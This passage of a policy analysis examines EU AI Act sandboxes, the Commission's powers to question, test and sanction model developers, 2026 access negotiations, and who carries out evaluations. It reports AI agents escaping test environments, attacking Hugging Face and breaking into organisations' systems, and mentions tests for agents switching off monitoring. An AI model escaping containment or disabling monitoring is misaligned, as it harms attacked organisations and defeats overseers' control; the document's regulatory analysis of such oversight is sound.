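Data protection sandboxes are closer in subject. Ahern points to the authorities in Luxembourg, Denmark and France, which have run sandboxes on questions where AI meets the GDPR, and the European Parliament's research service notes that Norway and the UK have also set up sandboxes for AI products. Malta has had a sandbox for technology assurance since 2022. Participants in such schemes, like the CV start-up, need to work out how a general legal duty applies to a particular system, so their later compliance would be more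 informative than the funding of payment companies. The EU's proposed sandbox for medicinal products may be a less direct comparison, because it could give developers a temporary, adapted set of rules, and its results would then reflect that flexibility as well as the regulator's advice.

### Uneven capacity and lenient authorities

Ahern argues that the AI Act's sandboxes face three challenges: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. Capacity depends on staff. To advise on the CV tool, an authority needs specialists in bias testing, product regulation and discrimination law. A credit-scoring system or a patient-monitoring service requires different specialists. Large countries can probably find these people, but a small authority may have to limit itself to projects its staff can understand.

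Member states can pool expertise by running joint sandboxes, which the Act allows and the recitals reproduced by Europalov encourage. The recitals also allow countries to start pilots before they have formally designated their authorities. In mid-2025 Ahern saw no sign that any country was pursuing a joint sandbox, and there are few encouraging precedents in finance. A joint sandbox requires authorities with different languages, procedures and data protection regulators to agree on each project.

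Differences in capacity contribute to the second problem. If one authority asks for a thorough test of ethnic bias and another accepts a written assurance, a provider may prefer the latter. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage and compares it to the uneven enforcement of the GDPR. Inconsistent advice would also harm firms that aren't looking for a lenient authority, because they couldn't rely on one authority's guidance to predict what another would accept.

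The main safeguard against providers seeking out lenient authorities is the Commission's implementing regulation, which requires common selection criteria and templates. Providers also gain little from a lenient authority, because the exit report is not an approval. Templates can ensure that every plan contains a section on bias, but two authorities may still disagree about how good the bias test has to be.

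Competition between sandboxes could be useful. Luxembourg plans to give firms a single point of contact, which a provider might reasonably prefer to negotiating with several regulators. A sandbox could attract many applications because it is helpful or merely because it is undemanding, and finding out which would require comparing the faults that different authorities find in similar products. Arbitrage is plausible but has not yet been observed, since providers had no choice of sandbox while only one country had a working one.

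### Weak incentives to join

The third challenge Ahern identifies is that firms may not want to take part. A participant has to show a regulator its algorithms, trade secrets and possibly its mistakes. In return it gets advice and some protection from fines. It does not get relaxed rules or a presumption of conformity, and it remains liable for damage.

A provider can prepare for the market without joining a sandbox by following harmonised standards once they are available, putting questions to the AI Office's service desk, paying a private company for testing, or running its own trial without supervision under Article 60 of the Act. Advisers have told Ahern that larger firms with good lawyers and test teams may see a sandbox as a delay that duplicates work they already do. She treats this as anecdotal, but it fits the firms' incentives, and if it is true, sandboxes would serve mostly small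 firms.

Small firms can take part in sandboxes for free, but The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether they have the legal knowledge to get through the application and the supervision that follows. The German pilot's organisers recommend admitting only projects that raise a fundamental legal question, one that interests other firms and that a lawyer could not simply answer. A start-up that needs only basic help would have to look elsewhere, even though it may be the least able to afford a lawyer.

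Spain's first call drew 44 applicants for 12 places while the duties for high-risk systems were still more than a year away, so there is some demand. This figure does not show how many suitable firms stayed out, or whether interest will last once sandboxes are no longer new. The Czech survey could help, because respondents can say they want the published methods without taking part. If many choose that answer, good guidance might serve them better than more places.

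Reformers disagree about how to make participation more attractive. Ahern cites Novelli and colleagues (2025), who suggest that a presumption of conformity would help speed up assessments. That would give firms a strong reason to join, but critics of financial sandboxes already worry that participation creates a false impression of safety, which a formal presumption would strengthen. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance for harm to third parties, which would protect them but add to the provider's costs. The appliedAI Institute recommends predictable procedures and access to data and testing facilities. These incentives seem safer because they help a firm improve its product without weakening later checks.

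### Legal advice without technical testing

A sandbox that offers only legal advice can tell the start-up that it must test for discrimination and can review its testing plan, but it cannot establish whether the tool discriminates. Experts who contributed to CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) call for technical testing and access to data, so that sandboxes become more than a series of regulatory meetings.

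Legal advice is useful even without testing. One contributor to the same note cites a national pilot, apparently the German one, that was mainly useful for revealing where laws overlap or conflict, which a bias test would not have uncovered. Some providers already have test results from their own staff or an outside laboratory and may need only a regulator's view of them. But an exit report based on documents could look to a customer much like one based on measurements.

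*The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a "core" sandbox project, in which the authority reviews documents and procedures, and an "extended" one, in which technical experts also test the system. These categories are the paper's own and have no legal status. The paper recommends the extended version for high-risk systems and proposes software, also called the Sandbox Configurator, to make the tests easier to set up.

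It would work roughly as follows for the CV tool. The start-up and the experts first state the question they want to answer, such as whether the tool disadvantages women. The experts then choose a suitable type of test, such as a fairness audit, and a measure, such as the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates. They write these choices into a configuration file in a restricted formal language that software can read. The Configurator then searches a shared catalogue for suitable tools, datasets and benchmarks, and assembles them into a test environment.

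The environment can run on the company's own computers, in a cloud or at a supercomputing centre. It records the data, software versions and settings in a log that reveals later tampering, and produces a report that the authority can add to the exit report. If the start-up changes its scoring instructions, the experts can rerun the same configuration and compare the results. This would improve on custom-built tests, which other authorities may find hard to repeat. Buscemi and colleagues want the core software to be open source, with interfaces that let others add tests for particular sectors.

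The published design includes two example projects, both invented. One follows a multinational's street-camera system through three rounds of tests over six months. The other concerns a start-up piloting emotion-recognition software in recruitment and other areas. It is presented as a success, although the Act largely bans emotion recognition in the workplace. The examples illustrate the intended procedure, but they provide no evidence about its cost, its reliability or how often it would find a fault.

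The Configurator would not have solved the German pilot's problem either. Better software can organise a test, but the two medical companies lacked data they could lawfully test on. A shared catalogue of datasets might help if it held records from patients like those the device is meant for. Someone would also have to decide which results are acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote before official technical guidelines or harmonised standards were available, and they treat their reading of the law as provisional.

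### What data would show an effect

In the CybeRights Center note, one contributor objects to calling sandboxes laboratories because they typically lack a hypothesis and a method that others could reproduce. A sandbox can be useful without being a scientific experiment. But the Commission and the AI Board are expected to evaluate the sandboxes, including their impact, and may ask an independent body to do it. That evaluation will depend on what authorities record from the start.

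Showing that a sandbox improved product quality would require measurements before and after the project on comparable data. The start-up tested its correction for the gap between men and women on the same applications that had revealed the gap, so it may have fitted the tool to that sample. A convincing test would use applications the start-up had never seen and would also check overall accuracy, since a tool can close the gap by ranking all applicants poorly.

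The authority would also have to follow products after release. Useful records would include the time from application to market, the length and cost of any conformity assessment, later complaints, and violations found by market surveillance authorities. It should also record projects that failed or withdrew, because studying only completed projects would make the sandbox look more successful than it was. To measure its own learning, it could record which legal questions a project settled, whether the answers went into public guidance, and whether other authorities adopted them.

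Testing whether a sandbox works requires a comparison group. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the authority could draw lots and follow both those admitted and those turned away. If it selects by score instead, an evaluator could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar in most other respects. Either way, applicants would have to agree when they apply to provide data even if they are not admitted. Some would refuse, and the authority should record how many.

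The main obstacle to measuring whether sandboxes work is the small number of firms involved. Suppose an independent audit later examined all 44 of Spain's applicants, and half of the 32 unsuccessful ones passed. Even if admission had been random, about 92% of the twelve participants would have to pass for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 65%, would require roughly 170 firms in each group.

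No single country is likely to admit that many firms in one round. If all 27 member states admitted twelve each, they would have 324 participants. That would be enough for such a comparison if the states could also follow a similar number of unsuccessful applicants. The states would have to agree on the measures beforehand and apply them to similar products. The AI Board already writes common templates for sandbox projects and could add a short set of required measurements before most of the sandboxes open.

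## How the Commission can open a model for testing

Participation in sandboxes is voluntary, but Articles 89 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act let the Commission question the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, order changes and impose fines, all without a court order. Each step has its own conditions, and developers can contest most of these steps.

### From questions to an evaluation

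An inquiry can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring or with a complaint. Article 89 lets downstream providers (firms that build another company's model into their own systems) complain about the model's developer. The start-up with the recruitment tool could complain if the developer of its language model withheld documentation that the Act requires it to share. A complaint does not settle whether the developer broke the law, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq, but it can give the Office a factual basis for an inquiry.

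Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline expires, if it gives reasons.

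Written answers only go so far. Suppose the developer reports that its model refused every request to help attack a power company's network. The Office cannot tell from the report how hard the testers tried. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Office may therefore evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
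- to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but only after it has requested information and the information it received is "insufficient". The Act does not define that word, so a developer could argue that its answers were complete and that the Office merely disliked them. The Commission can investigate systemic risk without an earlier request, but only in models already classified as having systemic risk. If a model below the computing threshold turned out to be good at hacking, the Commission would first have to classify it under Article 51 or request information about compliance.

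Before demanding access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. The dialogue could make an evaluation unnecessary, or help the Office decide what access to request. For example, the Office might learn that the developer keeps a version of the model for its own research that has no safeguards.

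If the Office still wants to test the model, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

The Commission depends on the developer to give it access to a model. It can penalise a developer that refuses, but it cannot take the model by force. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its supervision. The articles on models contain no equivalent powers.

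### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 mentions only access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and it is how most business customers use a model. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July and which entered into force on 10 August. The regulation lists six kinds of access, and each lets a tester find out something different.

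| Kind of access | What a tester can find out |
|---|---|
| API | How the model responds to large numbers of questions and tasks, and whether its usual safeguards hold |
| Internal access (not defined; probably the versions and tools that staff use) | What the model can do in versions that customers never see, such as one that does not refuse dangerous requests |
| Source code | How the software around the model works, including its filters and the tools it can use, and where these have gaps |
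| Weights, the numbers the model learned in training | Whether further training removes the safeguards, what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and which internal signals accompany a given behaviour |
| Hosting infrastructure | How well the developer protects the model against theft, and whether testers and customers are using the same version |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | How an agent behaves after a tester pauses it and alters its memory or instructions |

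In the power company example, the model refuses to help with the attack through the ordinary API, so testers can't tell whether it is able to help. A version without safeguards might succeed in 30 of 100 attempts on a simulated network. The Office would then know that only the safeguards prevent users from getting capable help with hacking. With the weights, testers could measure how much further training it takes to remove those safeguards. If a few hours on rented hardware is enough, theft of the weights becomes a serious risk, and the security of the hosting infrastructure deserves its own test.

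The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A dispute over missing copyright documents would hardly justify a demand for the weights, and a developer could contest such a demand. Where the objectives justify it, the Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and for other kinds of access as well. A developer therefore cannot refuse simply because it never gives outsiders such access.

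The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Many services block users who repeatedly ask how to break into networks, and an evaluator's requests would look much like an attacker's, so the provider would have to lift the block. But if the evaluation is meant to test whether the blocking works, the decision may need to specify one arrangement with safeguards and another without them.

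Access can also be too slow to be useful. The Commission may therefore set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each response) and throughput (the number of requests the service handles in a given time). Suppose the testers set an agent 500 tasks, with 20 attempts at each task and 200 requests to the model per attempt. Those two million requests would take 23 days at 60 a minute, or about 33 hours at 1,000 a minute. Latency matters because an agent needs one response before it can take its next step. If each response takes 30 seconds, a single attempt lasts 100 minutes, compared with ten minutes at three seconds.

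Companies that host models usually record how customers use them. The Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that could track its access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to handle them, or work out what the regulator suspects. But logs also help a provider notice a stolen password, and some safeguards use them to detect suspicious patterns across many conversations. Testers examining such a safeguard have to leave the relevant logging on.

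The regulation doesn't specify where the tests take place. Testers could work with the weights on the developer's computers, or the Commission could hold a copy, which would give thieves a second target. By September 2026 the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarizes a report by the German technology site Heise.

### Corrective measures and fines

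Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can demand measures against systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a weak or inconclusive test leaves it without a legal basis for such a demand.

The parties can also settle. During a structured dialogue, the developer in the example might offer to limit the model's hacking capabilities to customers it has vetted. The Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks the commitment, or the systemic risk changes significantly, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen the proceedings.

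Withdrawal works best on a model that the developer hosts itself, because the developer can cut off European customers. If the developer has published the weights, copies will remain on other people's computers. Withdrawal also harms customers who did nothing wrong. The recruitment start-up, for example, would have to replace its language model and repeat its bias tests. The Commission would have to consider that harm when judging whether withdrawal was proportionate.

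In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. A dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule would not meet the second requirement.

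Interim measures are also the part of the regulation most open to a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under the Act's provisions on detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and Article 92 does not mention emergency bans. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that the regulation merely lets it do so quickly.

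Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The cap is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing access, the same maximum as for a breach that the evaluation might have uncovered. If the cap for refusal were lower, a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

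Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. CMS reported that the draft regulation of March 2026 set the minimum at 14 days. Three weeks is still short for a technical dispute. If the Commission says that the model succeeded in 30 of 100 simulated attacks, for example, the developer may want to rebuild the simulation and repeat the attacks.

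The developer may struggle to repeat the Commission's tests, particularly if it had to switch off its logs during the evaluation and has no record of what the testers did. The developer can see the documents that the preliminary findings mention, but the Commission may redact them to protect confidential information. Unredacted files go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the developer's staff. The engineers who know the model best may therefore have to respond to a test they can see only in part. The Commission can reduce this problem by including its method and the relevant transcripts in the findings.

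The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends in court. The developer can contest the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Access by negotiation in 2026

The Commission did not have these powers until 2 August 2026. That April, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted it to selected organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. These organisations were to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, but no EU body was.

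OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say whether it had formally requested access. The Commission also had not decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, or the Commission's digital policy department would use OpenAI's model.

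Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, and negotiations over the terms lasted more than three months. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that one open question was how much of European computer systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos. It later eased the restrictions, but the position of foreign institutions remained unclear, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

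On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received access to a later version, Mythos 5, and was testing it. Anthropic had already produced Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to ENISA or, according to a person familiar with the matter, to the British institute. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

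By then the Commission's powers had applied for more than five weeks, yet Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the access. The prospect of a binding decision may have helped, though neither side said so. The Commission had already said it would continue to prefer dialogue, so such agreements are likely to remain common.

With an Article 92 decision, the Commission could have settled some of the disputed terms by setting the deadline, choosing the type of access and ordering Anthropic to switch off its logs. But the article permits access for evaluating a model. ENISA may also have wanted to use Mythos to repair weaknesses in European systems, as the members of Project Glasswing did, and the Act gives the EU no right to use a model for that purpose. The Act also cannot remove a conflict with American law. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and the Commission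 fines the company for not sharing it, the company may keep the model out of Europe.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because the press was reporting on the requests by 26 August. The requests followed two incidents that summer. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

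In its requests, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside recommendations. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology.

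On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

Press accounts differ on how many companies received the Commission's questions. Euractiv and Mondaq write that more than 30 received the copyright questions. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission gave that figure on 1 September for the safety and copyright requests combined. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later put the safety requests at about ten and the copyright requests at about 20. These figures roughly add up to the Commission's total, so "more than 30" almost certainly covers both sets of requests.

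The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission sent guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation along with the safety questions. Developers that follow it may produce results the AI Office can use, which would reduce the office's need to run its own tests.

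It is less clear how much pressure the requests put on companies. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request but may be fined for a misleading reply, and Mondaq describes the same rule for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. For models, however, Mondaq says a company can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91. According to Euractiv, the Commission can fine the company only if it also ignores a second request. The wording of Articles 91 and 101 supports Mondaq's account, though the Commission may well choose to send a reminder first.

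On 29 October, more than nine weeks after the requests went out, the Greek business publication Oikonomikos Tachydromos published an interview Virkkunen had given to European newspapers. She said the Commission had received the companies' answers and was analysing them. She called it unacceptable that agents had escaped from test environments and said some companies had not even noticed.

Neither she nor the Commission's spokesman announced an evaluation under Article 92, and Mätzler's article of 2 December discusses only the information requests. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 are not an Article 92 evaluation because they were done under an agreement with Anthropic. The Act does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it could have begun one confidentially, but there is no public record of anyone using the implementing regulation's access rules.

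### Unreleased and internal models

The summer's incidents happened during tests, which raises the question of whether the Commission can examine a model that its developer has not released. A limited release probably counts as a release. Under the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies it for use on the Union market in the course of business, even free of charge and presumably to only a few chosen customers. Mythos Preview went mostly to American companies, so its status would depend on whether any customer in the EU received it. The Act is less clear about models that have had no outside users, and it supports two readings.

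On the narrow reading, the Commission has to wait until a model is released, because Article 92 applies to general-purpose models and their providers. Research models and prototypes do not count as general-purpose models before release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing one on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release from the whole Act. This reading protects research, since a company could try out a risky idea without a regulator asking for the weights. It also fits Article 93, because a developer cannot withdraw a model it has never supplied.

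The broad reading starts from the duties that apply before release, such as notifying the Commission of an advanced model under development. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, not only from its sale and use. These duties would have little effect if the Commission could not check compliance until the model was on sale. Its 2025 guidelines accordingly treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. They also treat later versions that the same developer trains from that model as part of it, whether or not they have been released. The interim power to prevent a model "from being made available on the market" also makes most sense for a model that is not yet on the market.

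The broad reading is the better one for developers' duties, at least for models with systemic risk, because the notification duty would otherwise be pointless. It is a less secure basis for the Commission's access to models. The Commission wrote the guidelines and the implementing regulation itself, and neither can extend a law that Parliament and the Council adopted. A court could accept that developers must assess risks during development and still hold that the Commission may demand access only after release.

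A company that relies on a model for its daily work is no longer merely developing it. According to recital 97, however, the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises internal meetings might be exempt. A model that screens the company's job applicants would not be, because it affects their rights. The exemption arguably also excludes a model that writes the software the company sells, since that model is essential to its product.

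Under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This favours the Commission in the cases that matter most, but a recital cannot override an exemption in the articles. Even if a court agreed with the Commission, a ban on sales would not affect a model that the company uses only on its own computers. The Commission could instead impose a fine, or require measures to reduce the risk once an evaluation had shown it to be serious.

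The Commission can avoid part of the dispute when a developer already has a model on the market. If the unreleased model is a further-trained version of one the company sells, the guidelines treat the two as one model, and the Commission can demand access on that basis. It can also ask how the company secures its models and test environments, as it did in August. The legal doubt is greatest for a company that trains an entirely new frontier model, has never sold one in the EU, and uses it only for its own research.

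## Who will carry out the EU's tests

Only the Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing, but it will rely on others for much of the work. A safety unit in the AI Office is responsible for evaluation, and a panel of outside scientists advises it. Contractors are building tests for particular risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf. The Commission also plans a European evaluation capacity for 2027. The external evaluators that developers engage under the Code of Practice work separately, although their results can reach the AI Office.

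### The AI Office's safety unit

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, and its unit A3 deals with AI safety. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it assigned this unit to identify the systemic risks of very capable models, ways to reduce them, and methods for testing. Another unit handles regulation and compliance, including investigations. The Commission also created the post of Lead Scientific Adviser to ensure that model evaluations are scientifically sound.

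Because testing is separate from compliance, scientists have to pass their test results to lawyers. Suppose unit A3 finds that a model completes 12 of 40 simulated attacks on a company network. This may justify ordering the developer to reduce the risk. To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show that the developer broke a duty, for example by failing to assess the risk properly.

Much of the information that reaches the Office comes from developers. In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power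 and test results.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the most its rules allow, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and 49 are. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

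The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its working rules. For each task, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the chair. It pays them only for tasks the Office has requested, so members who prepare a warning on their own initiative are unpaid.

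The AI Office provides the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and passes on national authorities' requests for help. The regulation gives the Joint Research Centre no role in testing models.

The panel's main formal power is to issue a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The procedure has four steps:

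1. One or more members prepare the alert, either at their own initiative or as part of a task.
2. If the panel needs information from the developer, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it. At least a third of the members, or 20 people, must support this. The Office can refuse if the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it sees a risk to confidentiality.
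3. At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members, must approve the alert. The panel then sends it to the Office through a secure interface, with supporting evidence.
4. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It must either start measures under Articles 91 to 93, such as an information request or an evaluation, or close the alert.

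The two-week period covers only the decision on whether to act. The Office can ask for more information before deciding, and the period doesn't begin until the alert is complete, so a dispute over missing evidence could delay its start. The Office can also close an alert that all 60 members supported.

Requiring a majority protects developers from one scientist's unfounded suspicion. But to protect confidentiality, the regulation's recitals allow only the rapporteur and contributors to see the information obtained from the developer. If three people see it and 31 vote for the alert, at least 28 of those voters must rely on a colleague's account. The panel may therefore find it easier to issue alerts based on public evidence, such as a published method for getting round a model's safeguards.

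So far the panel has mostly helped the Office ask questions. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and how AI could speed up its own development. Members later contributed questions to the European Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

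When the panel met on 23 November, it was still defining its initial work on evaluations and on the main systemic risks. The European Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert or a recommendation on how long evaluations should take. Such a recommendation would help the Office set deadlines in access decisions, and external evaluators could cite it when a developer offers them too little time.

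### Contractors for each risk

The AI Office is buying some of the expertise it lacks. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology, and that bids were due by 25 August 2025.

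The tender has six separate contracts, called lots. Five cover types of risk, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. The questions below illustrate what each lot might involve.

| Lot | Subject | A question for the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Does the model help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen? |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Can the model find an unknown software flaw and exploit it? |
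| 3 | Loss of control | Does an agent switch off monitoring or leave its test environment? |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Can the model persuade people to act against their own interests? |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Does widespread use of the model weaken democratic processes? |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | Can evaluators run the same tasks on agents from different developers? |

For each of the five risks, the tender calls for models of how the harm could occur, evaluation tools, a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and continued monitoring. An equal split would give each lot €1.5 million, though the contracts may well differ in size.

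The first five lots broadly match the risks that developers must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) includes the risks covered by the first four lots in its list of what developers must address, along with threats to fundamental rights. The Office should therefore be able to compare a developer's assessment of each risk with a contractor's method for testing that risk.

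A French consortium led by the technology company Capgemini is doing the cyber work. Its other members are the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, Capgemini will model emerging risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance, and carry out technical assessments at the Office's request. The article does not name the tender or give the contract's value, but the subject and tasks match the second lot.

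The consortium might first work out how a criminal group could use a model to find a flaw in hospital software, write code that exploits it, and attack many hospitals at once. It would then build a test for each stage. A model that can find the flaw but not write the code poses a smaller risk, and a test of the final attack alone would not show this difference. The Office could ask the consortium to run the tests at short notice if a new model appeared.

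The Act doesn't make developers wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a contractor can't add that condition. The contract doesn't require audits before release either, though ITPro suggests that this work could lead to compulsory ones for the most capable models in the EU. In the nearer term, the Office may use the consortium's methods to judge whether developers' own tests were good enough.

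Contractors also have commercial interests. Capgemini and Wavestone advise businesses on adopting AI, which can lead them to partner with the companies whose models they are helping the Office assess. The non-profit AI For Developing Countries Forum told ITPro that the project's success will depend partly on whether it resists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. LNE's participation may help, since its main business is measurement. Publishing the test methods would help more, because outside researchers could check them, although some details of cyber tests have to stay secret.

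### The capacity planned for 2027

In July 2026 the Commission announced an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, in which it promised a European capacity for evaluating AI models. ECO, a Portuguese news outlet, reported in *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* that the Commission will issue a dedicated call for the capacity and wants it operational in 2027. It would cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office's regulatory work. The Commission notes in the plan that most of the leading organisations that test models for others before deployment are based outside the EU.

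The word "capacity" leaves the legal form open. The Commission could contract a consortium, fund an institute, or propose a permanent agency. A contract would be quicker, but it would eventually expire, and the staff might then leave. An agency would last longer but would probably need new legislation, which would be hard to complete by 2027. ECO asked the Commission for more details but had received no reply when it published its report, which gives no budget.

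In July the Commission was still preparing the call. On 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, on the action plan, but Uuk's account of the meeting contains no news of the call. The schedule looks tight. The 2025 tender gave bidders almost four months, so a similar call opening in January 2027 would close in late April, leaving eight months to choose a winner, hire specialists and set up secure computers.

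The planned capacity would also help developers meet their duties under the Act. This help could encourage them to share models before release, when the Commission's right to demand access is uncertain. But advising developers would create the same conflict of roles as a Union-level sandbox, in which the AI Office would advise a company it also supervises. The organisation could avoid the conflict by declining to evaluate any model it had advised on.

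### How the Commission appoints independent experts

For an evaluation under Article 92, the European Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 provides three ways to appoint them. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and may use that call to create a standing list of experts it can later appoint without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through an ordinary EU procurement procedure.

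The standing list would probably be the most useful, because an urgent evaluation leaves no time for a new competition. Direct appointment from the panel is also quick, but the Commission must check whether the new task would compromise the member's current work for the panel. If it would, another member has to take over that work. A scientist who had just helped write an alert about a model might not be the best choice to test it, since the developer could say the scientist had prejudged it.

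Before an appointment, the Commission must consider several possible ties between the expert and developers:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

If an evaluation began on 1 March 2027, the Commission would consider contracts going back to at least 1 March 2026. A testing company that had worked for a rival developer in September 2026 would have to explain that contract, even if it had never dealt with the developer being evaluated. The contract would not automatically disqualify the company, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account.

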